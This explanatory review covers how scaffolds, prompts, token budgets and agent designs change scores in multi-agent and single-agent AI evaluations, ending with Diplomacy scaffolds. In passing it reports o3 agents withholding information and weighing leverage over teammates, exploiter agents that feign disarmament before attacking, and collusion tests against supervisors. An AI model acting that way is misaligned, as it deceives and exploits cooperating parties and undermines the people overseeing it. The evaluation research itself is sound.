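# Elicitation in multi-agent AI tests: how scaffolds, prompts and agent architectures change the results

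## What a multi-agent test measures and how elicitation shapes its score

A multi-agent evaluation tests two or more AI agents, each built on a language model, that interact with one another or with a shared environment. Researchers use these evaluations to find out whether agents can share a task, bargain, or collude against the people supervising them. The result is usually a score attributed to a model, but the score also depends on what instructions, tools and memory the researchers gave each agent, how they let the agents communicate, how they divided the work, and how much computation they allowed. Elicitation means getting a trained model to show what it can do, through choices like these or through further training.

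The benchmark in *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, July 2026) tests agents on decisions that none of them has enough information to make alone. In the simplest task, two agents plan a menu for two guests. Each agent sees about half of the ingredients in stock and one guest's rating of every dish. They must agree on one menu within six rounds of conversation. The reward is the sum of the guests' ratings, or zero if the menu needs more of an ingredient than the kitchen has. The score is that reward as a percentage of the best possible one, which a solver computes. A harder version replaces the ratings with incomplete written descriptions of the guests. In a third task, three agents allocate ten jobs under limits on private and pooled resources, and one agent acts as leader and makes the final decision.

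The test covered seven models, each teamed with copies of itself. The solo baseline is the score of one agent assigned all of the team's work, and the coordination gap is that baseline minus the team's score. The GPT-5.1 team (November 2025 version) scored 95.6 on the numerical menu, 56.0 on the menu with written descriptions and 80.3 on job allocation. A single GPT-5.1 agent with all the information scored 96.7, 90.7 and 91.7 on the same tasks. On the numerical menu, the smaller GPT-4.1-mini scored 94.6 alone and 12.1 as a pair.

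The gap can be negative, meaning that the team outscores the lone agent. On job allocation, GPT-4.1-mini scored 49.7 as a team and 40.5 alone, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the agents catching one another's errors. When every team member had full information, the team's score rose to 55.0. However, the lone agent decided in one round while the teams had up to six, so extra computation may explain part of the advantage. To rule that out, researchers need a matched budget, which sets the same limit on tokens, money or time for both systems.

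Wang and colleagues ran every model inside the same basic program, which prompted it to estimate the situation, then plan, decide and reply. They warn that other prompts, tools or agent designs could change the results, and they describe their scores as performance under that program, not a full account of each model. They switched off the models' internal reasoning to keep token use comparable, and they varied the tools but not the partners or the length of discussion. Adding a solver and a constraint checker raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score on job allocation from 53.5 to 80.6 but lowered GPT-5.1's from 80.3 to 76.1. GPT-5.1's final allocation never matched the solver's last answer, which would have scored 96.7 on average.

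### Agents, scaffolds and the elicitation gap

A language model becomes an agent when a program, called a scaffold or harness, feeds it observations, runs the actions it writes and keeps its memory. Agent architecture means the arrangement of parts within one agent, such as planning and memory, or of roles and communication channels among several agents. A survey on the forum LessWrong, *survey of multi agent llm evaluations*, counts a test as multi-agent only if the agents have distinct identities (separate message histories are enough) and interact through a predefined structure. Ten copies of a model answering the same question in isolation would not qualify because they don't interact.

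*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes capability elicitation as experiments that unlock or enhance a model's latent abilities after training, to understand its capabilities. The techniques include better prompts, tools such as a command line, choosing the best of several answers, scaffolds, and groups of model instances that criticise or debate each other. A team of model instances can therefore be a means of elicitation as well as the thing under test. The institute is concerned that evaluators who skip elicitation will underestimate what a skilled or malicious user could get from the model.

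The size of the underestimate has a simple formula. Let S(m, c) be the score of model m in set-up c. Let c₀ be the set-up behind the reported score, and C the collection of set-ups that the evaluators tried within a stated budget, including c₀. The elicitation gap is

G = [highest S(m, c) for any c in C] − S(m, c₀)

If Wang and colleagues had reported only the runs without tools, DeepSeek-V3.2's gap on job allocation would be 80.6 − 53.5 = 27.1 points, based on the two set-ups tried. GPT-5.1's gap would be zero, which shows only that the one alternative tried did not help.

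G is a lower bound on the true shortfall, the difference between the reported score and the score of the best set-up anyone could build, because no evaluator can try every set-up. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about abilities in general. Prompting and fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) can show that a model has an ability, but not that it lacks one.

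The bound holds for true average scores. Measured scores are partly luck, so the highest of many is on average too high. Evaluators can also tune a prompt until it fits the particular test questions. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026), from an international network of government AI institutes, recommends exploring with two to five items, tuning on a separate set that typically holds 70 to 80% of the items, and reporting the score on the rest, which evaluators don't look at until the end.

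A simpler set-up often scores higher than the most elaborate one. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tests all 32 combinations of five agent components, such as planning and tool use. With the small model Llama-8B on the question-answering test HotpotQA, adding anything to the best combination lowered the score. Researchers more often run an ablation, removing one part of a system at a time to see how much the score depends on it. Here, that would test six of the 32 combinations, the full system and the five versions with one component removed.

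### Where a team can lose points

An agent's own prompt, tools and memory can limit its performance before it interacts with other agents. *MASEval* (Emde, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2026) traced one such failure to smolagents, a framework for building agents, which required a tool call at every step. GPT-5-mini responded by repeatedly asking the user clarifying questions. When it reached the limit of five questions, it misread the error message and repeated the call up to 23 times. Other models did not do this in smolagents, nor did GPT-5-mini in other frameworks.

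The message channel determines what agents can tell each other and when. In *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), two coding agents work at the same time, and a message from one appears in the other's next prompt. A warning can therefore arrive after the partner has written the conflicting code. The division of work also matters. Each agent sees only its own half of the assignment, so they can find a better split only if they first describe their halves to each other.

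When a test merges the agents' code, standard merging software can reject two compatible pieces over indentation, so Khatua and colleagues trained a small model to resolve trivial conflicts. Without a step like that, a test can record a formatting difference as a failure of teamwork.

Partners and opponents also affect the score. Wang and colleagues paired each model only with itself, so their results don't show how it would do with a different model. A score in a competitive test is meaningful only relative to the opponent, which is why Emde and colleagues used the same attacking agent when they compared defenders.

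The last choice is how to split the budget among the agents, and between communicating and working. It helps to compare best@k, the best result of k agents working separately, with team@k, the result of k agents that communicate. Suppose one agent succeeds 30% of the time. Four independent agents will then produce at least one success in 76% of cases (1 − 0.7⁴). A team of four that succeeds 60% of the time doubles the single agent's rate but does worse than the four independent agents, provided that someone can recognise the successful attempt.

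### A two-agent example

Suppose two agents each do half of a job. Each finishes its half with probability 0.8, and two finished halves fit together with probability 0.5, so the team succeeds 32% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5). If better elicitation raises each agent's chance of finishing to 0.9, the team succeeds 40.5% of the time. If it instead raises the chance that the finished halves fit together to 0.8, the team succeeds 51.2% of the time.

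Raising fit alone by 0.1 would give a success rate of only 38.4%, less than the same rise in individual skill would give. Fit is still the better target here because it has more room to grow. Perfect fit would raise the success rate to 64%, compared with 50% for perfect individual skill.

The calculation assumes that the three events are independent, but they may not be. Two copies of one model tend to fail on the same tasks. If they always succeeded and failed together, the team's rate would be 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% with no change in either copy's skill. Hard tasks may also produce halves that fit together badly.

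A researcher cannot tell from a score of 32% which part is weak. Agents that each finish their half 57% of the time and always fit the halves together would get the same score. To find the weak part, the researcher has to measure the parts separately or do one of them for the agents.

### What agents can do and what they tend to do

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) took the second route. Ten copies of a model work for 20 rounds on tasks that each need four pieces of information. Other agents hold most of the pieces, and a public directory lists who has what. Agents lose nothing by sending a piece, and all have instructions to cooperate and maximise the group's revenue. They complete about 204 tasks if they follow a fixed policy of requesting whatever is missing, sending whatever others request and submitting immediately.

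Teams of OpenAI's o3 completed 34, or 16.9% of that ceiling. When a program answered every request automatically, so that o3 only had to ask and submit, the teams reached 94.9%. When the program made the requests and o3 decided whether to answer, they reached 15.2%. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3 could do the work but withheld information. Its written reasoning supports this conclusion, since 39.3% of its private notes mentioned withholding or leverage over the others, compared with none for Gemini-2.5-Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.

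The conclusion is less secure for o3-mini. Its score fell from 50.4% in ordinary play to 17.2% when the program issued the requests, yet in ordinary play it had answered 94.6% of the requests it received. Automating the requests probably also increases the number each agent receives, which may explain part of the drop.

The experiment separates capability (what an agent can do when set up to do it) from propensity (what it tends to do in a given situation). Anwar and colleagues similarly distinguish capability failures from alignment failures, where a model has an ability but does not use it.

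Good elicitation means different things in capability and propensity tests. A bonus for each piece sent, worth a tenth of a task's value, nearly tripled o3's output. That result is useful to an evaluator who wants to know what o3 teams can achieve. But an evaluator can't tell from it whether o3 shares information when it gains nothing by doing so, because the bonus gave it something to gain. The maximum in the gap formula applies to capability tests. A propensity test needs conditions like those the agents will meet in use, and NAAIMES treats such tests as a separate kind that its guidance does not cover.

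### Three readings of a low score

Even in a plain capability test, researchers disagree about what a poor team result means. Some blame the set-up. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) takes this view, and objects that benchmarks with a fixed framework can register better models but cannot show which design choices matter most. If this view is right, the score should rise when someone improves the prompts, the communication channel or the division of work without changing the model. DeepSeek-V3.2's 27-point gain from two tools is a result of that kind. But a defender of this view can always propose one more set-up, so the view is testable only with a stated limit on the search.

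Khatua and colleagues argue that current models lack the skill of coordinating. They say they are interested in models' "intrinsic capability to cooperate", so they do not compare frameworks. Their pairs of leading models succeeded on about 25% of coding tasks, about half the rate of one agent doing both halves. They see strict workflows and supervising agents as workarounds that leave the coordination to human developers. On this view, a scaffold that raised the score might have supplied the skill the models lack. But a model always needs some scaffold to act, and Khatua and colleagues had to choose one too. They added a messaging tool to OpenHands, a program that its makers did not design for cooperating agents.

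A more sceptical reading is that the score can't be used to judge the model, because it mixes the scaffold's effect with the model's. Emde and colleagues built the same agent teams in three frameworks with three models of similar price and ran them on six kinds of task. The best and worst models differed by 14.2 points on average, and the best and worst frameworks by 12.4. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 90.4 on one set of travel tasks in the smolagents framework and 59.5 in LlamaIndex. No framework was best for every model, so none was a neutral setting for ranking them. Models from different price tiers would probably have differed more.

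Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) formalise the sceptical reading in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*. They write the score as S(m, c, j), where j is the scoring rule, and show that under some choices of c and j the score carries no information about m. Their example is a single-agent data-collection benchmark on which two leading models each scored 97.5 and a script with no language model scored 96.8. The scaffold itself retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the result, and the scorer checked the form of the answer without comparing its values to the truth. When the researchers left those decisions to the models and scored the actual records, eight models scored between 0 and 0.974 on a scale of 0 to 1.

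Zhang and colleagues conclude from this that a score supports a claim about a model's capability only if the scaffold leaves to the model every decision the test is meant to measure. Otherwise, evaluators should return those decisions to the model or present the score as the whole system's. A scaffold that assigns a team's work, orders its turns and merges its results can therefore produce a high score that is weak evidence of the model's ability to coordinate. The scoring rule also matters for teams. GPT-5.1's score on the menu with written descriptions rises from 56.0 to 79.9 when invalid menus earn partial credit.

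Anwar and colleagues consider dividing credit between a model and the rest of its system an open problem. They suggest borrowing from game theory, for example by using the Shapley value, which is the average amount a component adds across all possible orders of assembling the system.

### What existing tests cover

Most multi-agent tests measure failures to cooperate. The *survey of multi agent llm evaluations* found 32 papers, mainly by screening 500 Google Scholar results with OpenAI's o1 model and then reviewing the candidates by hand. Of these, 26 measure miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal fail to work together. About half measure conflict between agents with mixed objectives, often in simple economic games. Five measure collusion, meaning undesirable cooperation, and all five use party games such as Avalon and Werewolf. These categories can overlap. Few of the papers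 relate to the dangers named in AI companies' safety policies; three test persuasion, one tests autonomy and one tests AI research. One person did the searching and sorting, and the latest works in the bibliography date from 2025, so the counts give a rough picture of the field before the 2026 benchmarks.

According to the survey, those party games can help show whether an agent is capable of colluding, but they are poor evidence of its propensity to collude, because their rules encourage players to deceive.

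The effect of weak elicitation also depends on the kind of failure a test looks for. It makes agents look less useful than they are in a miscoordination test, and safer than they are in a test of their ability to collude. Evaluators may be slower to question the set-up when a low collusion score is the result they hoped for.

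## How large the shortfall is in single-agent tests

Each member of a team runs on a single-agent scaffold, so experiments on single agents show how much each member could gain from better elicitation. The gains range from nothing to several times the original score.

### An early estimate

In March 2024 METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, published preliminary experiments on agents built from GPT-4. The agents attempted 195 tasks, from setting up a web server to estimating quantities, with a limit of 500,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per task. METR first tested different versions of GPT-4 with the same basic scaffold. The raw model completed 5% of the tasks, while the June 2023 release, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions and use tools, completed 30%.

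METR then kept that release and improved the scaffold by adding tools for browsing and editing files, and a second model that picked the best of eight possible actions at each step. Success rose to 38%, a gain too small to rule out chance. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to raise an agent's ability dramatically once a developer has trained the model well. However, two open-source scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's basic one with the same model.

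The scores had stopped rising by 500,000 tokens, so a larger budget would have made little difference to those agents.

### Larger token budgets

Newer models can use far more inference compute. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues), a June 2026 study from the AI Security Institute (AISI), covers 12 models and seven benchmarks. The main experiment ran six models, three generations each from Anthropic and OpenAI, on five benchmarks. The other two benchmarks are cybersecurity tests that AISI had already run under similar rules, with ten models on one and five on the other.

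Every model in the main experiment ran in the same ReAct scaffold, a simple loop in which the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. McFadyen and colleagues made three additions, one of which raised the limit to between 5 and 30 million tokens per run. The model rereads the conversation at each step, and everything it reads counts toward the limit, so a hundred steps with an average conversation of 60,000 tokens use 6 million.

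The second addition was context compaction. A model can read a limited amount of text at once, and the smallest limit among these models was 200,000 tokens. When a conversation passed 130,000 tokens, the model summarized it and the scaffold replaced the earlier turns with the summary. This let the agent keep working, but it lost any detail the summary left out.

Agents could also submit up to 999 answers per run. In one condition they learned whether each answer was correct, and in the other they learned only that the scaffold had saved it. A run ended early if the agent gave essentially the same answer three times in a row. On most of the benchmarks, the score at a budget of t tokens was

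P(t) = (runs with a correct submission within the first t tokens) ÷ (all runs)

This curve cannot fall, because a later wrong answer does not cancel an earlier right one. Someone who sees only the agent's last answer would see a lower success rate than the curve shows. When the researchers counted only the first or the last submission in runs without feedback, success rates dropped on most benchmarks. The drop was largest in medicine, where agents replaced good answers with worse ones.

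| Benchmark | Usual token limit | Limit in the study | Gain from larger budget (points) | Gain from resubmitting (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
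| HealthBench Hard (clinical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The gains are averages across the six models. The two columns overlap because resubmitting uses tokens, so adding them would count some of the gain twice. The FrontierMath figures are based on 12 problems, each worth 8.3 percentage points.

The comparison shows almost no gain from a larger budget on the software benchmarks because it starts from the top of the usual range. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of the institute's work, starts from 1 million tokens and reports a gain of about 25% on those two benchmarks at 10 million. The size of the elicitation gap therefore depends heavily on the starting budget, and readers often cannot tell what that was, since 42 of the 61 published sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked for these benchmarks gave no token limit.

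Telling agents whether their answers were right helped most where they could not check their own work. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. On FrontierMath and TerminalBench, where agents could run code, feedback made no significant difference to final success. Users seldom have an answer key for hard factual questions, so the larger gain on the exam may not carry over to ordinary use.

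In cybersecurity, agents needed at least 10 million tokens to solve about 8% of AISI's short tasks. A longer test simulates an attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in line with the time a skilled person needs, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for a one-hour task, so a fixed token limit stops agents on the longest tasks first.

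### Newer models gain more from long runs

As models improve, a fixed token budget can understate their abilities by more. AISI estimated each model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which it succeeds 80% of the time. For the most capable models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon on cybersecurity tasks from about 2 hours to 14 hours. Among models released over the preceding year, the upward trend in time horizon was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. These horizons come from a fitted curve, so they are less certain than the raw success rates.

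McFadyen and colleagues examined the sources of progress on six of the benchmarks. Newer models solved more tasks on all six, succeeded more consistently on the tasks they could solve on five, and used fewer tokens per solved task on only four. However, AISI notes that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

Extra computation spent on resubmitting tended to help newer models less than older ones on TerminalBench and Humanity's Last Exam, because the newer models solved more tasks at the first attempt. With only six models, this pattern is suggestive at best.

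On HealthBench, every model's score stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. The models' limited medical knowledge may explain this. The cause could also be the scaffold, which offered no tools for that benchmark, or the model that graded the answers.

### Agents that stop too early

A larger budget helps only if the agent uses it. Fulcrum's *Agents are under-elicited*, a case study from June 2026, splits the shortfall into how much of a resource an agent uses before it stops and how much it gains from each unit. In the task, which comes from Fulcrum's earlier post *Inverse Rubric Optimization*, an agent has to learn a poetry judge's preferences. The agent writes instructions for generating poems, another model writes the poems, and the judge scores them against a rubric that the agent cannot see. Each scored poem uses one label from a fixed budget. When the agent stops, Fulcrum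 tests its final instructions on new topics. A score of 1 on Fulcrum's scale equals the advantage that seeing the rubric gives over having no guidance.

With a budget of 10,000 labels, Claude Opus 4.6 in the ordinary set-up stopped after about 2,600 and scored 0.47. With a better prompt and scaffold, it used about 9,800 and scored 0.85. The improved agent also scored higher at an equal number of labels. Its overall score per thousand labels was lower, at about 0.09 against 0.18, because later labels bring smaller gains than early ones.

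The better prompt contained two general notes. The first said that the task was learnable, that near-perfect instructions existed, and that a score of 4 was far from the best when 9 was possible. The second advised the agent to try quite different hypotheses and run controlled comparisons. The first note alone raised GPT-5.5's score from 0.133 to 0.412 with a budget of 1,000 labels. Agents given the notes did not use more labels, but they improved more per label.

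That note gives the agent information as well as encouragement. Evaluators can honestly include it only if they know a high score is possible, which they may not know for a test at the edge of current ability.

Getting agents to keep going was harder. Fulcrum first tried answering each submission with an instruction to work harder. In 13 of 15 runs with the largest budget, the agents eventually said they had nothing useful left to try, with more than half of their labels unused on average. Fulcrum also tried withholding the final evaluation until agents had used 95% of their labels. The agents used up the remainder on large batches of instructions they had already tested.

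The handoff scaffold worked better. Whenever an agent submits, the scaffold shuts it down and starts a fresh one in the same workspace. The new agent receives the saved instructions, a summary written by its predecessor and all the earlier results. Compacting the conversation every 40,000 tokens also worked well. Both methods shorten the text the agent carries forward, and Fulcrum suspects that long conversations reduce an agent's effort.

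Fulcrum gave the agents the same label budget but did not equalize their token use. Agents given 1,000 labels used nearly all of them anyway, but compaction and a staged version of the handoff used about 2.4 times as many tokens as the better prompt alone. Some of the gain per label therefore came from extra thinking, which would have counted against a budget set in tokens or money. The study also covers only one kind of task, with five hidden judges. A more elaborate scaffold, in which a manager agent divided the labels among subordinate agents, brought no improvement, though Fulcrum does not rule out that more work on it would help.

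### Changing the scaffold

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, kept the questions fixed and changed the agent's basic loop, which a different prompt or a larger budget leaves in place. GAIA tests general assistants on questions that require browsing, reading files and working through several steps. Starace gave five models 139 questions from the two easier of GAIA's three levels, with three attempts at each question and the models' internal reasoning switched off.

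ReAct was the simplest of the three scaffolds. In planner-actor-rater, the model took separate roles to plan, carry out and review the work. In planner-then-executor, the model wrote a plan without using tools and then followed it from a fresh prompt.

On the harder level, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with planner-actor-rater. These scores exclude attempts that failed because of a software fault affecting Anthropic's models. Counting those attempts as wrong answers shrinks the difference between the best and worst scaffold from 28 points to 14. Excluding them seems fairer, since the failures don't reflect the scaffold's design, but the remaining questions may be easier.

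A larger problem with the 28-point figure is that it mixes the effect of the architecture with that of the tools. The ReAct agents had a web browser, while the others had web search and a text editor. The two planning scaffolds are a better comparison because they had identical tools. On the harder level, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 75.2% with planner-actor-rater and 86.0% with planner-then-executor, though the margins of error overlap. On the easier level, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 22.6% with planner-then-executor, clearly worse than with either alternative.

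Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. The Claude models fit this prediction on the easier level, where the differences between scaffolds were 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. They didn't fit it on the harder level, where the differences were 26, 22 and 28 points. GPT-5.5 varied by only 4 and 6 points on the two levels. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a strong model will make up for a poor scaffold, or that a scaffold suited to one company's models will suit another's.

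The agents that scored better on the harder level made fewer tool calls. ReAct agents averaged 22 per attempt, compared with 8.8 for planner-actor-rater and 6.4 for planner-then-executor. ReAct agents also recovered less often after a tool error.

### When added parts lower the score

*More Is Not Always Better* looks at smaller changes. Its five components are blocks of text in the prompt for planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. On HotpotQA, Llama-8B averaged 0.233 over ten repetitions with tools alone and 0.177 with all five components. On mathematical word problems, accuracy was 43% with tools, structured reasoning and reflection, and 24% with all five components.

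Because the experiment covers all 32 combinations, it also yields exact Shapley values, which measure each part's average contribution to the score. On HotpotQA, tools add 0.177 and planning subtracts 0.029. These averages don't show how the parts interact. In one run, tools alone scored 0.284. Adding only structured reasoning lowered the score to 0.217, and adding only reflection lowered it to 0.212, but adding both lowered it only to 0.271. A researcher who tested the two additions only separately would have overestimated how much they lower the score together.

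The harm was smaller in stronger models. Llama-70B scored 0.369 with tools alone, 0.441 with tools and reflection, and 0.372 with all five components. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored between 0.395 and 0.398 with every combination the researcher compared for saturation, from tools alone to the full set. These larger models had only one run each. Haiku did poorly in Starace's planner-then-executor scaffold, however, so a model can tolerate extra instructions in its prompt and still do badly when the agent loop changes.

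Two features of the experiment limit how well its results apply to larger agents. The tools component included the command for submitting an answer, so part of its apparent value comes from letting the agent answer at all. Agents also had at most four steps per question, so planning and memory had little chance to help. The result is a good reason to test a simpler scaffold, but it gives little reason to remove memory from a team of agents that works for hours.

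### Models trained in one scaffold

The mismatch sometimes begins in training, because developers of open models often fine-tune them on records of agents solving programming tasks, and most of the public records come from the OpenHands scaffold. In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) ran four such models and their two base models in four scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. The table gives the percentage of issues each model resolved.

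| Model | OpenHands | OpenCode | Claude Code | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (base) | 29.0 | 18.4 | 23.2 | 8.0 |
| SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B | 52.6 | 8.4 | 44.2 | 37.6 |
| SERA-32B | 54.2 | 35.8 | 33.4 | 26.4 |
| Qwen3-32B-Nex-N1 | 50.5 | 26.2 | 50.8 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (base) | 25.2 | 27.6 | 26.8 | 14.0 |
| Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B | 49.7 | 35.8 | 46.0 | 20.4 |

A fine-tuned model learns the conventions of its training scaffold along with the skill. SWE-Lego scored 8.4% in OpenCode mainly because OpenCode could not interpret the model's tool-call format, so most runs contained no usable action. Two other models had learned to work with a conversation length that conflicted with a fixed limit in Claude Code, and their requests failed until the researchers adjusted the set-up. The table shows their scores after the fix.

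Thangarajah and colleagues think that differences in planning explain much of the rest. Scaffolds differ in whether they include a written plan, how they break up the work and when they move from exploring to editing. In Claude Code, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model resolved 42.8% of the issues without a plan, 48.2% with its own plan and 57.8% with a plan by Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the planning phase allowed up to 500 turns of exploring the code, so the gains reflect extra computation as well as planning. The gain with Sonnet's plan also reflects a stronger model's analysis.

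They then fine-tuned the Qwen model on 576 successful Claude Code runs that included a plan and its execution. When the model wrote its own plan, the training added 7.6 points in Claude Code and smaller gains in two scaffolds it had not trained in, 5.2 points in mini-swe-agent and 2.0 in OpenCode.

The researchers attribute the divergence to fine-tuning because the base models' scores vary by fewer points. The case is weaker when the losses are measured as percentages, since the base Qwen3-32B loses 72% of its OpenHands score in mini-swe-agent, while SERA-32B loses 51%. The fine-tuned models also beat their base models in 15 of the 16 comparisons, all except SWE-Lego in OpenCode. So training usually improved performance in unfamiliar scaffolds too, though the gains varied widely.

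A test that runs every model in the same scaffold can still rank them wrongly. SWE-Lego leads the Nebius model by 3 points in OpenHands but trails it by 27 in OpenCode. The same could happen in a team test such as CooperBench, which runs its agents in OpenHands.

### What a team test can inherit

A designer who builds a team test on a strong existing scaffold gets some of these gains without further work. METR (2024) recommends that a scaffold at least let the model reason step by step, use a command line and handle tasks that exceed its context limit. METR called its advice informed guesswork, but Fulcrum's results with compaction support the recommendation about context limits.

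*Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (METR, 2026) compared Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents with METR's default scaffolds, one of which is a plain ReAct loop. Neither company's agent produced a longer time horizon for Opus 4.5 or GPT-5. A simple scaffold that handles tool calls and long conversations properly may therefore be enough for software work, even if it doesn't come from the model's developer. Starace's results suggest this may not hold for other tasks.

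Compaction and reliable tool calls carry over to multi-agent tests with the scaffold, but prompts do not, since advice on optimising a score may be useless in a negotiation. Resubmission is harder to carry over because an agent cannot take back a message it has sent to another agent. Compaction and handoffs also create a new risk in a team, because a summary may omit a promise that a partner is relying on. This problem could not have appeared in these studies, which tested agents working alone, but a designer can look for it in the transcripts.

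Even with a good scaffold, dividing a large token budget among several runs can lose the gains it would give a single run. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten separate runs that each had a tenth of the tokens, counting a success if any of the ten succeeded (best@10 with a fixed total). The ten short runs did better once the total reached about 219,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, 5 to 10 million on TerminalBench, and 23 to 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro. With smaller totals, the single long run did better. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 still did better in one long run at the full 10 million tokens.

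A short calculation shows why. If one agent with the whole budget succeeds with probability p, and each of k independent agents with an equal share succeeds with probability q, dividing the budget pays off when

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ > p

For p = 0.6 and k = 4, each agent needs a success rate q of only about 20.5%. That is easy to reach if a quarter of the token budget is usually enough for the task. If the task needs more than a quarter of the budget, q is zero and extra agents do not help.

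Agents in a team can divide the work as well as the tokens, so each may need fewer tokens, but they often have to read the same background first. Suppose the budget is 10 million tokens and each agent uses 1 million to read the existing code. A single agent would have 9 million left for the work, while a team of four would have 6 million, or 1.5 million each. If the hardest part needs 2 million and can't be split, the team fails because no agent has enough tokens to finish it. Messages use more tokens still, because the recipient rereads them at each later step until the scaffold removes or summarises them.

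AISI's cybersecurity results suggest that splitting a token budget among agents could hide much of their capability. The best models had an estimated time horizon of about 14 hours with 50 million tokens but about 2 hours with 2.5 million, which is what each agent would get if twenty split the 50 million equally. Giving each agent the full 50 million would remove that limit, but the team could then use twenty times as many tokens as a single agent. Reports of matched-budget comparisons therefore have to include both the limit per agent and the total.

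## Diplomacy: rewriting the game description and the prompts

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, each controlling a European power in the years before the First World War. The map has 34 supply centres, and the first player to hold 18 wins. Before each turn the players can bargain in private, but their promises aren't binding. They then write their orders in secret, and all orders take effect at once. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring province or support another unit, and a fleet can also carry an army across water. Units of equal strength block each other, so many attacks need support, sometimes from another player's unit.

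A human player sees the position on a map, but a language model usually gets it as text and has to work out which provinces touch, which ones a fleet can enter and who could attack where. It must also write orders in a fixed notation, and a support order fails unless it matches the move it supports. The text gets longer as a player gains units, so a winning player has the most to read.

### Welfare Diplomacy

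Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare Diplomacy*, built an early scaffold that let language models play without further training. They also changed the rules, because in the standard game one player's gain is always another's loss. In their version, each player earns welfare points every winter, equal to its supply centres minus its units on the board. The game ends after a fixed number of years, usually ten in their tests, and each player tries to maximise its own total. All the players can gain by disarming together, but a disarmed player is easy to attack.

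The scaffold's first prompt contained the rules and the required answer format. The second contained summaries of past conversations, the current turn's messages, the last three turns' orders, the owner of each supply centre, and a list of every unit and the provinces it could reach. The model replied with private reasoning, orders and messages.

Mukobi and colleagues measured welfare when one model played all seven powers. Their measure is the geometric mean

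W = (u₁ × u₂ × … × u₇)^(1/7)

where uᵢ is player i's welfare points per year. If one player earns nothing, W is zero however well the others do. The best possible result comes from dividing the centres peacefully and disbanding every unit in the first year. Six players then earn five points a year and one earns four, so W is about 4.84. GPT-4 scored highest of the models tested. It and Claude 2.0 beat players that chose random legal orders, but many of the other models did not.

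To measure exploitability, the researchers replaced one or two players with exploiters. An exploiter played like GPT-4 until the others had largely disarmed or three years had passed. It then switched to a conquest policy trained by reinforcement learning, and disarmed again near the end to collect points. With one exploiter, the measure is

E = highest value, over the five countries tested, of [uᵢ when i exploits − uᵢ when nobody does]

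A single exploiter could profit at the others' expense. The model-based agents went on disarming beside aggressive neighbours and failed to organise a joint defence. The size of E is uncertain. It may be too high, because each country's result as exploiter came from one game and the highest of five noisy results tends to be an overestimate, or too low, because a better exploiter might have gained more. Mukobi and colleagues first tried prompting language models to exploit the others, but this worked much less well than the trained policy, and relying on it would have made the agents look safer than they were.

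The researchers had designed the prompt on GPT-4, and they also tested versions with parts removed. With the weaker Claude Instant 1.2, some removals raised welfare, though never to the level of random play. They suspect the shorter text confused the model less. With Claude 2.0 and GPT-4, the removals they tried left welfare unchanged or lowered it. Most games used more than three million tokens, which limited the researchers to five games per condition.

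They also reported that most models had high basic proficiency, and suggested that future models might need little extra work on the scaffold. But their proficiency score is the average of three percentages: answers in a readable format, valid orders, and supply centres that some player owns. A model that scored 100% on the first and last would still get 90% if only 70% of its orders were valid.

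### From tables to plain text

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025), published at the large AI conference AAAI in 2026, presents a scaffold that lets any language model play the standard game with negotiation. Many earlier systems had to be trained on the game. Meta's Cicero, which reached human level in 2022, learned from human games, and *DipLLM* (2025) fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3 to play without negotiation. DipLLM's board description already left out default facts, such as a province being empty.

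Duffy (2025) recounts in *How We Made AI Diplomacy Work* that the first version of the new scaffold listed every territory, unit and possible move in tables that grew each turn. Games froze, and the models took random actions, many of them illegal. Paech then asked, "Could you play the game given this context?" The team agreed they could not and rewrote the game description in plain text.

In the later version, the entry for a territory lists its owner, its neighbours, the nearest foreign units and the nearest supply centres that the player does not hold, with a route to each. The program computes these routes separately for armies and fleets. The entry also lists the possible moves for the unit there and the units that could support each move. The rest of the prompt contains the player's goals, its rating of each rival on a scale from enemy to ally, a private diary, recent orders and the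 current phase.

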